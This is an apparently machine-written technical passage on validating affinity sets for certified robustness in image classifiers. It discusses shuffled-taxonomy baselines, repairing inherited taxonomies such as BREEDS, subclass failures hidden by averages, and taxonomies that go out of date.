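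### Comparison with shuffled sets

In CIFAR-100, a wrong answer picked at random stays in the right superclass about 4% of the time (4 of 99 cases). The chance rate is much higher when groups are larger. In CIFAR-10, with six animals and four vehicles, it is 47%. Ma and colleagues measured 80% for untargeted attacks, which is well above 47%, but the same result on CIFAR-100 would be much further above chance.

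The baseline is less obvious for stable sets of varying size, because Leino and Fredrikson's 78% superclass match includes one-class sets, which would also fit a random grouping.

A general way to get a baseline is to shuffle the classes among groups of the same sizes and repeat the measurement. Researchers have done this for several tasks that use class trees, though not for certificates.

Shi (2026), in *What Drives Hierarchy-Aware Image Retrieval*, trained three systems to rank photographs of related birds above those of unrelated ones. The system trained on the real taxonomy scored 0.390, where 1 is perfect. The one trained on species alone scored 0.307, and the one trained on a shuffled taxonomy scored 0.222. Shi judged all three by the real taxonomy, which put the system trained on the shuffled one at a disadvantage. The result shows that the training groups should match the test groups,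 but not that the real taxonomy is a good choice. Shi also tested only one shuffle.

*SEAL* (2025) describes a method for sorting pictures into known and new categories. Replacing its broad labels with random ones lowered accuracy from 66.2% to 30.3% on birds, and from 65.3% to 29.6% on cars. With 50% random labels, accuracy on birds was 51.2%, so a partly wrong hierarchy also lowered accuracy.

*Making Better Mistakes* used a design closer to what affinity sets need, because it judged each network by the tree used to train it. The networks trained on random trees still made much more severe mistakes. Apparently a network can't easily learn to keep its errors within groups that have no visual basis. The paper warns that this may limit attempts to impose relationships chosen for a particular application, which would include sets based purely on consequences. At several settings, however, the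 random trees led to fewer mistakes overall.

Comparing a choice of sets with one random shuffle is not enough to validate it. *Leveraging Hierarchical Structures for Few-Shot Musical Instrument Recognition* (2021) compared a standard classification of instruments with ten random trees. The best random tree matched the standard one in classification performance, although its mistakes were much more severe when measured by its own structure. The worst did significantly worse than using no tree. A test with only one random tree could therefore have suggested either that the choice of tree matters for performance or that it doesn't.

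The corresponding test for affinity sets would take little compute. One could shuffle the 20 CIFAR-100 superclasses a thousand times and calculate a strict network's affinity VRA for each shuffle without retraining. Training new networks on a few of the shuffles would then show how much training contributes.

EuroSAT has only ten classes, so a comparison could cover every alternative. The first design lets every class be confused with highway and river, and one could test the other 44 possible pairs in that role. Leino and Fredrikson suggest that allowing for a few simple, reasonable mistakes recovers roughly half the benefit of relaxed top-3 robustness. If forest and pasture worked nearly as well as highway and river, the size of the sets would explain the gain better than the reasonableness of the mistakes.

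Doing well in this comparison wouldn't make a set acceptable. A set containing an edible mushroom and its poisonous lookalike would probably outperform most shuffled sets because the two are hard to tell apart.

### Repairing an inherited taxonomy

Developers who inherit a taxonomy can correct it before using it. The best-known example is BREEDS, a group of benchmarks that Santurkar, Tsipras and Madry built from ImageNet in 2020. WordNet arranges ImageNet's classes by meaning, so a group may have little visual unity, and groups at the same depth may differ greatly in breadth. The researchers rearranged this hierarchy by hand and then measured how well people performed the resulting tasks. The measurements are good evidence that people can recognise the groups, but not that they would tolerate confusion within them. People easily recognise mushrooms as a group, for example, but would not want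 a model to confuse poisonous mushrooms with edible ones.

BREEDS trains a classifier on some members of each group and tests it on others. Bai and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 20 CIFAR-100 classes from four superclasses. An adversarially trained network chose the right superclass for 87.9% of pictures from classes it had trained on and 82.5% of pictures from classes it had not. An ordinary network scored 90.9% and 80.8%.

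The method could also check individual sets, though nobody seems to have used it that way. One would leave one class at a time out of training and see which set the network assigns that class's pictures to. If a network trained without streetcars usually assigns them to the set with buses, rather than to their official set with lawn-mowers and rockets, the official sets probably need correcting.

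### Failures that a good average conceals

Even sensible sets can hide a class on which the model fails. *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem for models trained on broad labels. A model may separate benign from abnormal lesions well on average and still label a rare, dangerous kind as benign. If a test set has 95 squamous cell carcinomas and five melanomas, a model that misses every melanoma can still find 95% of the cancers.

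Affinity sets can hide a second kind of failure, in which a network always favors one class in a set. If a network certifies {leopard, jaguar} for every photograph of either animal but always ranks leopard first, its affinity VRA on these photographs is 100%. A survey that records only the top answer would still count no jaguars.

Reporting results for each fine class solves both problems, and the differences between classes can be large. *Analysis and Applications* covers an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network whose accuracy under a PGD attack was 52.1% overall, 71.6% for cars and 25.3% for cats. Leino and Fredrikson give a separate rejection rate for highways but no table of certified results by class.

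Some important subclasses have no label. Sohoni and colleagues cite a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. It did much worse on patients without a chest drain, the usual treatment, who are the ones who still need a diagnosis. An affinity set can include this group only if someone has labelled it.

The method GEORGE looks for unlabeled subclasses by clustering a network's internal representations of the pictures within each broad class. It then trains a new network to do as well as possible on its worst cluster. Across four image tasks, this reduced the error rate on the worst subclass by 22% on average, compared with 51% for a method that had the true subclass labels. The clusters are an imperfect substitute for labels, but developers can use them to spot a group within a class on which the network performs poorly.

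### Sets that go out of date

Classes and the reasons for grouping them change over time. Shi grouped the 200 species in a 2011 bird dataset using a 2025 checklist. Only 163 names matched exactly after standard clean-up. Approximate matching handled 18 more, and the other 19 needed manual work. Some of these mismatches may be only differences in spelling, but each required a decision that could put a bird in the wrong group. The published archive lacks the final list of species and groups, so nobody can reconstruct the taxonomy exactly from it.

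The same checklist shows why even a current taxonomy may be of little use. Of the 124 genera in the dataset, 87 are represented by only one species. If each genus were an affinity set, those 87 species would get no relaxation.

A set can also become invalid even if the classes stay the same. If the heart clinic starts sending "unknown" patients home with an appointment for another recording, "present" and "unknown" no longer lead to the same action. The old certificates remain mathematically correct, but they allow a confusion that could now delay treatment.

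The developer can change the sets without training a new network, because the scores stay the same and repeating the comparisons takes only moments. But splitting a set may cause many new rejections, because the network was never trained to separate the classes that used to be together. Adding a class takes more work because the developer has to train the network to recognise it, which changes the scores and invalidates every earlier certificate.
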